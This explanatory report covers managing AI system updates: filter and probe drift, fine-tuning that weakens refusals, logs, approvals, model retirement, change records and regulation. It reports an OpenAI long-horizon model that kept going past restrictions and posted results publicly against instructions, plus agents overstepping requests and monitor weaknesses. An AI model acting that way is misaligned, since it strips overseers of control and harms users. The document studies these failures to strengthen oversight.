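The most direct remedy is a small holdback group of randomly chosen cases that the system does not affect. At the hospital, this would mean withholding the warning for some flagged patients. If 100 of the 1,000 get no warning and so no treatment, about 20 will have the complication. That gives a rough estimate of the model's true precision, 20%, with a 95% range of about 12% to 28%. But treatment would have prevented ten of those complications. Withholding 400 warnings would narrow the range to about 16% to 24% but would lead to 40 avoidable complications.

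Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that withholding warnings is especially hard to justify once the model is part of standard care. Adam and colleagues add that doctors may lose trust in a system that randomly treats similar patients differently. The benefits office has an easier choice because its comparison cases can receive more attention instead of less. It could send 500 randomly chosen fast-track claims to full review each month. If caseworkers find nearly all the errors, the office could estimate a 4% error rate to within about 2 percentage points. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 250 hours of staff time a month and delay some sound claims.

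Ansari and colleagues propose a calculation that avoids withholding warnings. It starts from the effect of the treatment and the increase in the number of patients who receive it. In the first hospital example, treatment lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, and the share of patients treated rises from 0% to 10%. The average effect on all patients is therefore −0.10 × 0.10 = −0.01, and

corrected precision = recorded precision − (average effect ÷ share flagged) = 0.10 + (0.01 ÷ 0.10) = 20%.

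In the researchers' simulations, this kind of correction closely recovered the models' true performance. Without it, the measured precision was off by about 65% and the sensitivity by about 40% when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points. But the correction requires knowing the treatment's effect, which is hard to estimate. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so simply comparing treated and untreated patients gives the wrong effect, and no test can confirm that the hospital has accounted for every relevant difference. If the hospital wrongly believes that treatment lowers the risk by 15 points, it will calculate a precision of 25%. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient or hospital stay, and the evidence for it so far comes from simulation.

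To avoid copied labels, the office can have caseworkers label claims before they see the sorter's answer. This takes longer if the suggestions save time, and caseworkers lose any help with difficult claims. It would be less work to label only the test set this way and allow suggestions for the much larger training set. The office can measure copying by hiding the suggestion on a random half of 1,000 claims. If caseworkers disagree with the sorter on 10% of the claims they label unaided and on 6% of those where they see the suggestion, the suggestions are probably influencing them. The office would still have to recheck some claims to learn which labels are right.

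The office can also mark every record that the system influenced. A useful mark shows which version produced the output, whether a person saw it and whether that person acted on it. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may need to record their use of models like this to keep predictive modelling viable. However, busy staff have to do the marking, and they don't always know what influenced them. The marks also can't show what would have happened without the system's influence.

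The best way to use the marks is also unclear. One option is to drop the influenced records before retraining. In Adam and colleagues' simulations, dropping every new record that the model had flagged worked nearly as well as removing exactly the false labels. But those models kept their original training data, which still included many high-risk patients. If the hospital in the first example dropped its 1,000 flagged patients and had no older data, it would be left with 9,000 low-risk people and 100 complications. Vaid and colleagues tried dropping influenced patients and, separately, giving the model the mark as an extra input. Neither fully restored performance. Ansari and colleagues warn that adding treatment as an input can make the problem worse, because treated patients were often sicker to begin with and the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk.

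The office also needs the marks if it ever undoes a change. A rollback restores the old sorter, but the records created under the new one stay in the database, and the next retraining will use them unless someone can identify and exclude them.

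## Which safeguards can stop fitting after a change?

When the benefits office changes its AI system, it usually keeps its existing safeguards, which may include a filter for harmful answers, a log, an approval step, an older version to fall back on and a contract with the supplier. Staff based these on how they saw the old system behave. A new version may write differently, work faster, use other tools or have wider permissions, so the same safeguards may protect people less well.

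### Filters tuned to the old outputs

Suppose the office also runs an assistant that answers claimants' questions. In a year it writes 200 harmful answers, such as advice on faking a payslip. A filter catches 90% of them, so 20 reach the public. The office then installs a new model, and the unchanged filter catches only 70% of its harmful answers because they are phrased differently. If the new model also writes 200 harmful answers a year, 60 reach the public. To keep that number at 20, it would have to write no more than about 67.

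Many filters score each answer and block those that reach a threshold. In a hypothetical example, the scores of harmless and harmful answers form two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold blocks 1% of the harmless answers and 90% of the harmful ones. If every answer from a new model scores about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower, the filter blocks 0.1% of the harmless answers and 70% of the harmful ones. False alarms fall from 100 to 10 per 10,000 harmless answers, so staff who judge the filter by complaints about blocked answers would conclude that it had improved.

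Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured shifts of this kind in probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model without changing the probe or threshold. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. It fell by at least half in one comparison, so needless blocking was the more common failure.

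As in the hospital simulation described earlier, the AUC stayed almost the same, moving by no more than 0.0058, because the ranking of the prompts hardly changed. Shire and Kim found an easy repair. They scored a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and moved the threshold until the probe flagged 1% of them again. In the nine comparisons where they report this result, the repair brought false alarms back to the target rate. It does not show how many harmful prompts the probe catches. To measure that, the office needs prompts it knows to be harmful.

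Sometimes the ranking gets worse too. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested unchanged probes on two small open models after twelve kinds of update. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, while further training lowered it that much in 43% to 54%. Drops of this size occurred in 57% of cases for probes for private information, compared with 8% for probes that predicted refusals.

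In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 of the weakened probes by mapping the new model's internal activity back onto the old model's, though by a lenient standard that counted recovering half of the lost AUC as success. When Shire and Kim tried similar repairs, the ranking stayed good, but with one form of the repair the false-alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. A team that checked only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have considered those probes repaired.

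*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) argues that developers should retrain such classifiers at every model update. Many updates may not require this, since compression did little harm in Duan's tests and a new threshold worked well in Shire and Kim's. Checking the classifiers at every update takes less work than retraining them and is easier to justify.

Filters that read only the finished text are easier to move from one model to another, but *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) cites evidence that they can become overconfident when the model writing the answers changes. The mismatch is larger when a chatbot becomes an agent, because harm can then come from a series of actions. In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing filters on records of agents using a computer. On average, the filters recognised between 20% and 29% of the unsafe runs, depending on the model behind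 the agent. Filters that the researchers retrained on whole runs recognised 82% to 92%.

The retrained filters also raised more false alarms. The published percentages imply that an agent based on GPT-5.5 had 195 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones. Llama Guard 3, a filter for conversations, flagged 7 of the unsafe runs and 4 of the safe ones. A retrained Llama Guard flagged 181 of the unsafe runs, but also 32 of the safe ones, nearly half. An office that installed the retrained filter would catch far more unsafe runs but would also need people to deal with the false alarms.

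### When further training weakens the model's own caution

Developers train most language models to refuse harmful requests. A customer can weaken this safeguard by accident when fine-tuning a model, which means training it further, for instance on an office's past letters so that it learns their tone. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even harmless, widely used training data could make a model less safe, though to a lesser extent than harmful data.

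*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same weakness in language models that process sound. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that safety tests also give less consistent results after fine-tuning, so passing a single test is weak evidence that a model is safe.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals could collapse after training on 100 harmless examples, while the model's general ability declined only mildly. A team that tested only whether the model still did its job would notice little. According to the researchers, the model still represents what is harmful, but the training disrupts the narrow pathway that turns that representation into a refusal. That would explain why a few safety examples restored refusals in their tests.

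Countermeasures that act during training have had mixed results. Guo and colleagues tried two methods that limited the early damage, but both protected less well as the amount of training grew. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) proposes scoring training examples by how much they are likely to weaken safety, which would let a developer leave out the riskiest ones. The office can't work out from this research how much safety its own model would lose, so it has to test refusals before and after its own training.

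Fine-tuning can make the model refuse fewer harmful requests and, at the same time, make the filter miss more harmful answers. Suppose the 200 harmful answers came from 4,000 harmful requests, of which the model refused 95%. After fine-tuning, it refuses 90%, and the filter's catch rate drops from 90% to 70%. The model now gives 400 harmful answers, and the number that get past the filter rises from 20 to 120.

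| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmful answers written | 200 | 400 |
| Harmful answers that pass the filter | 20 | 120 |

Refusals fell by only 5 percentage points and the filter's catch rate by 20, but six times as many harmful answers now reach the public. If one team tests the model and another tests the filter, each could report a tolerable decline and miss the combined effect.

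### Logs that omit new actions

A log contains only what its designers thought worth recording. For a model that only scores claims, the claim number, score and time may be enough. If the model later becomes able to send letters, the same log could record that a claim went back for more information but not that the model wrote to the claimant's landlord. If the landlord complains, the office cannot establish what the letter contained or why the model sent it.

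*ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes a tool for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI law. Its list of logging faults includes missing event types and logs that do not identify the system version. Without the version, harm that appears late is hard to trace even when the log contains every action, because a letter sent during a staged rollout could have come from either version.

The problem is worse for agents that use many tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that existing agent software does not keep good enough records to trace a series of actions, partly because the formats differ. That is a broad claim about a varied market, and an organisation can add its own logging. But it has to do so before the harm occurs, because it cannot recover details that were never recorded.

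Some monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and a new model's reasoning can be less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less reliable for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This finding is based largely on adversarial tests.

### Approval steps designed for shorter tasks

The benefits office gave its model permission to send letters at a time when the model sent at most one per claim. A newer version follows up on missing documents by itself. In one week it writes to a claimant four times, to her employer twice and to her landlord once. The permission covers each letter, but no caseworker would have approved all seven together.

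In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software developers described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the developers had asked. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that permissions chosen in advance may not suit a later situation.

Asking a person to approve every action is a weak safeguard when a task involves hundreds of actions, because attention fades. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and problems with user review were a factor in 105. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions to go ahead without asking. In 31, the request for approval had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports had both problems.

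OpenAI encountered a more serious mismatch with an internal model it had built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one case it published results on a public website despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

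OpenAI's tests before release had not captured this behaviour. Its controls applied mostly to single actions, so a series of acceptable steps could still lead to a result that nobody would have approved. The company paused internal use of the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and made it easier for users to see what the model had done. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has looked at it.

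OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited internal access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

This account is encouraging, but it gives no detection rates. Because of randomness, the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. OpenAI also already knew about the situations it replayed, so they are weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar problem. The monitor itself needs adjusting. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing needless interruptions, so its settings will also depend on the model in use.

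*PASTABench* (2026) reports that reviewing whole sequences of decisions is still uncommon. Most existing filters for agents check each decision separately, and some of the others return a verdict only after the task ends, when it is too late to prevent any of the actions.

### Fallback versions that no longer exist

The office can roll back to an older model only while the supplier still offers it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI has a different policy, as does Microsoft, which sells access to models from several developers.

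| Supplier | Notice for a generally released model | What happens at retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | Requests fail |
| Microsoft | Retirement normally 18 months after launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before | Standard deployments move to a replacement unless the customer has opted out |

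Many harms take more than sixty days to appear. If the office installs a new model in March and the supplier retires the old one in May, the office has no fallback when it sees the results of the first appeals in August. This timetable is realistic, because Anthropic notified customers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model stopped working on 30 November. Notice has also become shorter. A 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months.

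Published minimum notice periods are not always a safe basis for planning. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for developers on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI's general minimum is six. Its policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement. One customer complained on OpenAI's forum in a post whose title ends "without required notice".

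Customers can also lose their fine-tuned models and stored tests when a provider shuts down a model or tool. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model at the same time as the model it was based on. Microsoft sets separate dates for the two. In May 2026, it had already retired one GPT-4o release from its standard service but planned to keep fine-tuned versions running until October 2027. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its hosted evaluation tools, so customers who kept their tests there had to move them to repeat an old comparison.

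Even if a fallback is available, it may no longer fit the rest of the system. If the office changed its filter's threshold to suit the new model and then restores only the old model, the threshold will be wrong again, so the office has to restore both together.

### When the supplier changes what is running

The office may be running a different model from the one it approved. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o and began moving customers on its standard regional service to GPT-5.1. Microsoft publishes such schedules in advance, and customers can usually test a replacement on its global service about 90 days beforehand. But GPT-5.1 was not available on the standard regional service until the upgrade, so no customer could have tested it there first.

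Microsoft offers three settings for these upgrades. A customer can upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade only when the current version retires, or turn off automatic upgrades, in which case the service stops on the retirement date. The last setting may be the safer choice for the benefits office if caseworkers can process claims by hand for a few days, because an outage is easier to notice than a silent change.

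Suppliers leave most of the checking to customers. Nagvekar (2026), in *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry*, writes that Microsoft expects customers to evaluate a new model, migrate to it and validate their applications before the deadline. But the supplier knows what it changed in the model and its servers, while the office knows which claims went wrong, so neither can easily find the cause alone, whatever the law requires of each. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of published work, the difficulties reported most often were organisational gaps, including fragmented ownership and unclear accountability, and isolating a root cause across components.

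A customer can reduce the problem by keeping the same model version, usually by requesting it under a name that includes its release date. A name without a date may later refer to a newer model. In a thread title on OpenAI's forum, one customer reported a regression in non-English voice services between an undated name and a dated version, but this was a complaint, not a controlled comparison.

Fixing a version prevents the supplier from replacing the model's weights without notice. Microsoft says that the weights of its generally released models stay fixed and that security patches to the surrounding software do not affect outputs. This promise is useful but covers only part of the system. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers made answers worse even though customers were still requesting the same models. The office's instructions, data sources, tools and claimants can also change.

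The interface to the model can change too. Anthropic removed three settings that control randomness from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, so a customer who adopts that version can no longer use them, even with an older model. A customer who stays on an old model also misses the supplier's fixes in newer ones, including fixes for safety faults.

A fixed version lets the office decide when to change and gives it time to retune its filter, extend its log and run both models side by side, but only until the provider retires that version. Microsoft doesn't extend retirement dates, while OpenAI says that some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

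## What should be recorded when a system is changed?

Suppose an appeal in August reveals that the benefits office wrongly refused a claim in March. To find the cause, staff need to know what the office was running in March and what it has changed since. They can look this up in a change record, a dated entry stating what the office changed, why, what it expected, what it tested and when it will review the effects. Staff should write most of the entry before the change takes effect, because some facts can't be recovered later and people who know how a change turned out tend to misremember what they expected.

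The record has to identify every part of the system, including the parts that stayed the same, because someone may change one of those later. It also has to show which claims the new version processed and when, since a staged rollout reaches different people at different times.

The record should state the expected gains and harms specifically enough that they could turn out wrong. Reviewers can check whether "errors fall from 4% to 3.5%", whereas "better quality" will seem true whatever happens. The record should also list the tests nobody ran and any objections from staff, so that later reviewers know where to look first. It needs an owner and review dates, or nobody will look at it. It should also include the condition for rollback, because people can agree on one more easily before anybody has to defend the change.

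### One change followed for a year

Here is a complete invented record for an update to the claim sorter, opened on 24 February 2025.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Replace sorter 6.1 with 6.2. Raise the fast-track threshold from 0.80 to 0.83, because 6.2 gives higher scores |
| Parts that stay the same | Instructions version 14, medium computation setting, income register format of January 2025, server software 3.8, no tools, ten-minute fast-track check |
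| Dates and claims affected | A random 10% of claims from 3 March and 95% from 17 March. The other 5% stay on 6.1 until 30 September |
| Purpose | Fewer wrong payments on the fast track |
| Expected gain | Sorter errors on the fast track fall from 4% to 3.5% |
| Possible harm | A wider gap between seasonal workers and year-round employees |
| Tests run | 1,000 old claims: 6.1 routed 900 correctly and 6.2 routed 915, with 40 repaired and 25 newly wrong. Two-week trial with six caseworkers |
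| Tests not run | Foreign pensions (only nine such claims in the test set). Effect on the fraud team, which reads the scores |
| Dissent | Two of the six caseworkers thought 6.2 scored foreign-pension claims too high. The owner went ahead because nine claims could not settle the point |
| Owner | Head of claims processing |
| Reviews | 10 March 2025, 3 June 2025, 3 March 2026 |
| Rollback | If more than 6% of fast-track claims in a monthly sample are wrong, restore 6.1 and the 0.80 threshold together. If only one type of claim gets worse, send that type to full review. The supplier withdraws 6.1 on 30 September |

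The owner added three entries later.

| Review | Entry |
|---|---|
| One week | 6.2 has scored about 920 claims and sent 51% to the fast track, close to the expected half. Fewer claims than usual fell below the fraud team's cut-off, because the new scores are higher. The team will raise its cut-off before 17 March. Too early to judge errors |
| Three months | Full review of 1,000 random fast-track claims found 36 sorter errors (3.6%). This fits the expected fall, but chance could also explain it. Because of the caseworkers' objection, staff also reviewed 400 random foreign-pension claims and scored them with both versions. 6.1 wrongly put 14 on the fast track and 6.2 put 38 there. From 9 June all foreign-pension claims go to full review (record 36) |
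| One year | Staff rechecked about 3,200 foreign-pension claims that 6.2 scored between 3 March and 8 June 2025, and corrected 258 decisions. They looked for a wider gap for seasonal workers and did not find one. On 4,000 sound claims that both versions scored before 30 September, the gap in true-positive rates grew by 0.4 points (95% interval −1.6 to 2.4) |

The note of dissent led to the most important finding. If 3% of claims involve a foreign pension, a random sample of 1,000 fast-track claims contains only about 30 of them, and the office could easily have missed the extra errors. Because the office knew when 6.2 started scoring these claims and when it stopped sending them to the fast track, it had to recheck only 3,200, which takes 1,600 hours at half an hour each. Without those dates, it might have had to recheck the whole year's 14,400, which would take 7,200 hours.

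The result for seasonal workers is useful too, because the owner wrote down how large an effect the check could have missed. The gap probably did not grow by more than 2.4 points, but it may have grown by less. A later investigator could not have judged from an entry reading "no problem found" whether anyone had looked properly. The office could make this comparison only because the record included the date when the supplier would withdraw 6.1, so staff knew to score the claims with both versions before then.

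### Why separate records need a shared timeline

On 7 April, another manager at the office cut the fast-track check from ten minutes to four and opened record 33. Suppose the office knew exactly what share of fast-track claims ended in a wrong decision after the caseworker's check.

| | Until 16 March | 17 March to 6 April | From 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored by 6.1 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
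| Claims scored by 6.2 | Not yet in full use | 2.6% | 3.2% |

The owner of record 31 might compare early March with May, see that wrong decisions rose from 3.0% to 3.2%, and blame the new sorter. Putting both changes on one timeline shows that the sorter reduced wrong decisions by 0.4 points and the shorter check increased them by 0.6. The 5% of claims still on the old sorter also got worse on 7 April, which makes this explanation especially convincing.

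Anthropic needed the same kind of timeline to separate the three overlapping changes to Claude Code in 2026. At the benefits office, the timeline should also include changes that other organisations make, such as a new format for the income register, and outside events that bring in unfamiliar claims. But a timeline can't separate the effects of two changes that start on the same day and affect every claim. A shared calendar of planned changes would let the office reschedule one of them.

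### What chemical plants already do

Factories that handle dangerous chemicals have had to manage changes formally for more than thirty years. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires this in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), a rule that aims to prevent chemical accidents or limit their consequences. It covers listed substances above set quantities, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine.

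Paragraph (l) of the rule, which anyone can read in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes. The procedures cover chemicals, technology, equipment and ways of working, as well as changes to buildings and facilities that affect the process. Before any such change, the employer has to address five points:

- the technical basis for the change
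- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- the time period necessary for the change
- who must authorise it

The employer must also inform and train the affected staff, including contractors, before the changed part of the process starts up. If the change makes safety information or operating instructions out of date, the employer must update them.

Most of this suits the benefits office. Training staff before start-up would mean telling caseworkers about foreign pensions before the new sorter scores real claims. Recording the time period is useful for stopgaps, which can easily become permanent, like the workaround that hid a fault in Anthropic's servers for eight months. The rule can also apply to changes in personnel. Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, a law firm's commentary, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum on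 when organisational changes need this kind of review. By the same reasoning, shortening the caseworkers' check should be recorded as a change even if the software stays the same.

The rule's exemption for "replacements in kind" works badly for language models. In a plant, an engineer can usually check whether a new valve matches the old one's specification, but no specification for a language model is equally complete. Two versions with the same name and interface can differ in thousands of answers, and Anthropic's routine traffic change in 2025 would have looked like a replacement in kind. An AI team could reserve the exemption for cases where the model, settings and software are identical, and check a sample of outputs even then.

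Paragraph (l) also doesn't require the employer to check months later whether the change had the expected effect. Other paragraphs require a safety review before significantly modified facilities start up, an investigation that begins within 48 hours of a serious incident or near miss, and an audit at least every three years. But the audit only checks that the procedures are adequate and that people follow them. The later review dates are an important addition for AI systems, whose effects are harder to predict from the design.

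### Which changes the current rules catch

Rules on AI differ in how much they require when a system changes. The main rules for medical devices, US banks and high-risk systems in the EU do not cover all the changes described here.

| Rule | Changes that trigger a duty | Changes that can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| US rules for medical devices | A change outside the approved plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission | Changes within the plan need no new submission. A hospital's changes to its own staffing or checks are not changes to the device |
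| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or any change to the assessed purpose, needs a new assessment | Changes the provider planned in the first assessment. Minor changes to systems already in use when the rules start |
| NIST framework | None, because it is voluntary | All |
| US guidance on banks' models | None directly, because it is not enforceable | All, and the guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI |

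The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets device manufacturers get certain future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is its current guidance for devices with AI functions. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without seeking separate authorisation for each, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains.

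For instance, a company whose software finds fractures on X-rays could plan to retrain it on new images and release each version only if it still finds at least 92% of fractures. Extending the software to look for tumours would need a new submission. Such a plan contains much of what a good change record needs, and the company has to write it before it knows the results. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios, which should help with less obvious cases.

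The EU AI Act uses a similar distinction. A "substantial modification" is a change after release that the provider did not plan in its first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The provider then has to reassess the system. The Act also requires technical documentation describing relevant changes over the system's life, automatic logs of events, and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. Providers and users have to keep the logs for at least six months. This is too short for many late effects. The log of a March decision could be gone by the end of September, before an annual review examines the decision the following year.

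The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed sensitive uses, such as decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. For a system already in use on the relevant date, the requirements apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

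If the benefits office's sorter is in use before December 2027 and its design stays essentially the same, the office and its supplier could have until August 2030 to comply. A significant redesign in 2028 would bring the duties forward by about two years. The later deadline is a reasonable way to avoid disrupting existing systems, but it gives suppliers a reason to postpone a worthwhile redesign or describe it as minor. A record of exact versions and test results would help a regulator judge whether a change was really minor. The law that postponed the duties also removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

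The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, recommends monitoring systems in use and planning for appeals, incidents, recovery and change management. These are sensible headings for the office's own procedures, but the framework doesn't specify how large a change must be to require a new test.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced detailed 2011 guidance for US banks on 17 April 2026, recommends an inventory of models, adequate documentation and continued monitoring, including for models from outside suppliers. It advises basing the timing and extent of validation partly on how often and how much a model changes. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, the guidance suggests telling those affected about the model's limitations and considering limits on its use or closer monitoring.

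This guidance is not compulsory. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying notice from the regulator of US national banks, confirms that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

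On 4 November 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap for generative and agentic AI with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the US government's new term for AI. The framework creates no new requirements, but it shows what an examiner may ask about. It suggests stronger controls where a failure would have worse consequences, however simple the technology. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if model updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications change its behaviour. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions.

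### What organisations record in practice

People outside an organisation usually see only its release notes, which have varied in how well they covered what later mattered. OpenAI has said that its release notes for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o gave too little information about what had changed. Its published warning about GPT-5.6 going beyond what users wanted was relevant to the file deletions that followed, but did not mention the folder mix-up that OpenAI later blamed for them.

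Software projects on GitHub keep a dated history of every code change but rarely show which AI models were involved. If maintainers discover that a particular model version has a blind spot, they may be unable to find the other code it affected.

Internal records are probably better than public ones. Anthropic could date each of its Claude Code changes to the day, which suggests its basic records were sound. The investigation still took weeks, and in 2025 its engineers at first missed the link between complaints and the traffic change. Good records make it possible to trace an effect, but somebody still has to compare them with the complaints. These examples come from well-resourced companies after visible failures, so they are weak evidence about how a typical public office or small business documents its changes.

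### Which fields earn their cost

The usual objection to such records is that staff copy the last entry, managers approve it unread, and the organisation learns nothing from the full archive. Formal rules can also go unread. A Fisher Phillips commentary guesses that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel professionals have read OSHA's 2009 memorandum. The figure is based on experience rather than a survey, but it is plausible.

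Much of the work of keeping records can be avoided. Software can record versions, dates and the claims affected every time something changes, with no extra work for caseworkers. These fields are the most valuable for tracing a late effect and the hardest to reconstruct. If the office makes 200 changes a year and a full record takes three hours, full records for every change would take 600 hours. If software logs every change and staff write full records for only 20, the writing takes 60 hours.

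The office needs a good rule for choosing the 20, and the OCC's framework is a better starting point than expected importance alone. Several of the changes that caused trouble at Anthropic had looked minor. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists the factors an examiner may consider, including how serious an action's consequences are, whether anyone can reverse it and how much the system can do without permission. By these factors, a new threshold for paying claims deserves a full record, but a new colour on the caseworkers' screen does not. A reworded instruction probably deserves one if it affects which letters the system sends.

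Among the fields that people have to write, the expected effects, missing tests, dissent and rollback condition are worth the effort, because each takes a few lines and contains something the software cannot supply. Staff may not voice dissent if a manager or a court could later read their names beside an objection, so the office can record the objection and the reply without naming the person. It should assign ownership to a post instead of an individual, so that the one-year review still happens if the person holding the post leaves.

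Long statements of purpose are less useful, as are lists of risks that would apply to any update. Extra signatures add little unless the signers have time to challenge the change. If nobody has used a field in a year of reviews and investigations, the office can consider dropping it, though a rollback condition may be valuable even if the office never needs it.

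## How can an organisation check for effects that appear later?

Late effects appear in different data and at different times, so one general review after three months would miss many of them. If reviewers are overloaded, the queue grows within days, but a rise in wrongful refusals may not be visible until people appeal. The benefits office can set a check and a date for each possible effect.

| Possible effect | Check | When |
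|---|---|---|
| New errors on familiar claims | Run both versions ten times on the same 1,000 old claims | Before release, then monthly on the version in use |
| Wider gaps between groups | Score the same live claims with both versions and compare each group's error rates | At three months, and again after the appeals |
| People catch fewer errors | Plant known errors among the claims | Before release, then at one, three and six months |
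| Overloaded reviewers | Track minutes per item, the age of the oldest item and the share nobody reviews | Weekly from the first day |
| Spoiled data | Have caseworkers relabel a random sample without seeing the sorter's answer or the old label | Before each retraining |
| Safeguards that no longer fit | Send stored harmful and harmless requests through the filter, look for a test letter in the log, and restore the old version on copied claims | Before release, and after any change to a safeguard |

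The monthly run on old claims can reveal changes that nobody announced, such as a fault in the supplier's servers. Running each claim ten times lets staff use the Reliable Change Index to separate real changes from random variation. The claims must stay out of training, or the score will improve without the sorter getting better.

Staff plant errors by altering copies of old claims so that the sorter's suggestion is wrong. Suppose caseworkers catch 160 of 200 planted errors before an update and 130 of 200 three months after it. Their catch rate has fallen by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 24. The planted errors should resemble those the new version makes, because caseworkers may still be good at spotting the old kind. Software has to remove the planted claims before anyone is paid.

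An organisation needs to measure both how long reviewers take and how many planted errors they catch. A shorter queue can mean that reviewers are working faster or that they are reading less, and the organisation can tell which only from the catch rate.

Running many checks produces false alarms. If the office looks at 20 independent figures a month and each has a 5% chance of looking bad by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is 64%. The office should therefore decide beforehand which bad figures are enough to act on and which should only lead to a second sample.

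### Running the new version silently

In parallel running, the new version processes live claims while the office acts only on the old version's results. This can reveal crashes, slow responses and shifted scores without affecting any claimant. It also tests the new version on current claims, including kinds missing from the test set.

The office can save review time by checking only the claims on which the versions disagree. If the versions route 1,000 of 20,000 claims differently, a full review of those 1,000 takes 500 hours, compared with 10,000 hours for all 20,000, and shows which version makes fewer routing errors. This doesn't reveal errors that both versions make, so it measures the difference between them but not how good either one is.

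Parallel running roughly doubles the computing cost. Engineers must also stop the silent version from sending letters, so the office cannot see how that version would handle the replies. The office also cannot see how people would adapt to the new version.

That adaptation can even reverse a comparison between two models. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which two models draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the new model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages people to send it harder requests. The new model succeeds on 70% of those and the old one on 30%. In the second round, the old model receives 80 routine requests and 10 hard ones, while the new model receives 10 routine and 80 hard. The old model therefore has the higher overall success rate, at 83% compared with 72%.

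| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Success on hard requests | 30% | 70% |
| Overall success in the second round | 83% | 72% |

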